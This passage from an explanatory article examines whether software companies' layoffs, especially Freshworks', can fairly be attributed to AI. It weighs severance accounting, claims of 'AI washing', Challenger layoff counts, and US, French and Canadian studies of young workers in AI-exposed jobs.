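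Accounting differences also affect the comparison. Monday.com expected $30 million to $35 million in severance and related costs and another $30 million to $35 million in office costs, but subtracted about $15 million for share-based pay. Kovar described the subtraction as a non-cash credit, and it probably reflects shares that departing staff would no longer receive. Atlassian included pay during notice periods, some of which another company might count as ordinary salary if people kept working until they left. Restructuring charges may also exclude bonuses that staff had already earned.

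None of these explanations establishes whether AI caused a layoff, because severance depends on who leaves and on what terms. Freshworks paid almost the same per person in severance in 2024, when it did not cite AI for its layoffs.

The low charge does mean Freshworks took less financial risk. Based on the rough salary guesses above, saved pay would cover its severance costs in about ten weeks. Atlassian would need more than six months if each person it laid off had cost $200,000 a year. A company that can recover its costs as quickly as Freshworks doesn't have to be very sure about AI to try a cut.

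### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that have other main causes. Two executives told Reuters at the World Economic Forum in January that companies already planning layoffs would use AI as an excuse, according to LexisNexis' *Atlassian to cut roughly 10% jobs in pivot to AI*. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) pointed to both AI and a wider industry slowdown since the pandemic, and noted that companies faced scepticism.

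The evidence for AI washing is mostly circumstantial. Companies that cite AI often have another good reason to cut costs, such as slower growth or a falling share price. They may also expect investors to like the explanation. Block's shares jumped roughly 22% when it announced its layoffs, and Atlassian's rose nearly 2% in after-hours trading, but Freshworks' shares fell after its announcement. Investors in all three companies were also reacting to other news, such as Block's rising profits.

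Others think the effect is real. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that companies like Atlassian could use AI tools to become more efficient, especially in product development, and so need fewer resources. The better productivity studies partly support him, at least for recent tools. But his claim about what companies could do doesn't show that Atlassian had already made these gains when it chose which 1,600 jobs to cut.

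Tyler Manee, whose 13-person company, Ability Ops, helps customers set up Monday.com, told Kovar that his staff could now use AI to produce a client demonstration in an hour from the transcript of a conversation. They used to build it by hand. He did not think AI could replace them, because it got "80 percent of the way there" and someone had to finish the job. A business that small might use the extra speed to serve more clients, but a company with 4,500 people and a profit target has more reason to ask whether it still needs them all.

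Denials deserve some suspicion too. Monday.com and HubSpot may have been telling the truth, but they had reasons to play down AI, just as Freshworks had reasons to play it up. Software companies that charge by the user have little reason to suggest that AI lets businesses employ fewer people. They also need their remaining staff to keep adopting AI tools, and people may be reluctant if they think they will lose their jobs as a result.

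A more useful test is whether a company can name the work that AI has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), a trade-publication article, reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast both wanted employers to name this work in their plans. Freshworks partly passes, because Woodside named coding, testing and billing emails but gave no job numbers for any of them. "AI washing" is therefore too strong a term for what Freshworks did, though it fits some of the headlines better.

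### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Most press reports on the number of AI layoffs use the monthly count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That was the highest monthly figure since May. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

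Total announced cuts fell by 41% over those months, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI's share must therefore have risen from a little under 5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Such a rapid change could mean that AI tools had become good enough to replace people, or that employers had become more willing to cite AI when cutting jobs they would have cut anyway. The count can't distinguish between these explanations because it relies on the reasons employers give.

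The monthly figures are also very uneven. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, so employers attributed no more than about 1,300 cuts to AI in October. HubSpot announced 660 cuts that month and denied that AI efficiency was the cause. When the total is that low, the way one medium-sized company explains its layoffs could raise or lower it by a third or more.

Some of the jobs may not disappear for years. CFi.CN cites consumer goods company Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts in November, more than any other industry. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies", and connecting it to long-term plans. That makes it less convincing to explain the AI claims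 as a passing fashion in the software industry. But he spoke of "automation and AI" together, and warehouse robots are very different from coding tools.

Another weakness is that the 142,393 "AI layoffs" include people who lost their jobs to pay for AI, while readers will probably assume that AI now does the work of everyone counted. CFi.CN lists Atlassian with Block and Snap among companies that announced large layoffs because of AI, although Atlassian mainly said it needed the money to invest in AI.

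Freshworks' layoffs would be hard to classify for a similar reason. The company cut some of the 500 jobs because it merged its sales teams, but what Woodside told investors about engineers is a reason to count others under AI.

AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, a small number beside the well over a million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. US employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Any effect AI is already having on employment is more likely to show up in particular occupations and age groups than in the national totals.

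### What employment studies have found

To avoid relying on employers' explanations, economists usually rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then check whether employment has fallen further in the more exposed ones. Software development is near the top of most rankings.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford University, found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure is a gap between groups, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. An employer can produce the same gap by not replacing people who leave.

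The same economists had explained their method in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, to compare workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same companies. Poor sales at a company should hurt both kinds of jobs, so the comparison removes much of that effect. The paper's first version put the relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs at 13%. It also found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better.

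This is fairly strong evidence that something happened to young people in exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI was responsible. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring and interest rates had risen. Freshworks' first reported layoffs came in December 2022, too early for AI coding tools to explain them. Comparing people within a company doesn't fully rule out these other causes, because a company that had hired too many young programmers might cut back on them and leave its other staff alone.

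The Banque de France (2026) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. So far, employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Canadian employers were hiring fewer young people even in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the job market was weak for young people in general, although AI could still have made it somewhat worse in exposed jobs.

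The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. None found mass unemployment caused by AI. In both the American and French studies, young people in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others, though the Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, and because AI tools have improved quickly, figures from 2025 may already understate their effect.

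None of the studies covers India, where most of Freshworks' employees work. AI might take over the routine programming that foreign companies have long sent to Indian engineers, or it might make those engineers so productive that companies send them more work. Freshworks brought its CX teams together in India in the same months that it was praising its coding tools, so it evidently did not see AI as a substitute for having engineers there.

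### From national averages to one company

The same national average can result from very different behaviour by individual employers. If 100 companies would each employ 100 young people in exposed jobs without AI, a 19% gap could mean that every company employs 81 of them, or that 19 companies employ none and the other 81 change nothing. The average therefore can't be used to work out which kind of company Freshworks was.

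The layoff counts have the same limitation. The 21% national share combines companies that attributed every cut to AI with companies that never mentioned it, so applying it to Freshworks' 500 cuts would not show that AI caused 105 of them.

The studies are more useful for judging which effects of AI are plausible. They suggest that employers have so far responded to AI more by hiring fewer young people than by dismissing large numbers of existing staff. Freshworks' growth in 2025, with hardly any extra staff, fits that pattern better than its layoffs do. Some of AI's effect on jobs at the company may therefore have been reduced hiring, which layoff announcements don't cover. Freshworks has not published the ages and job titles of the people it has hired since 2023, which would help show whether that happened.
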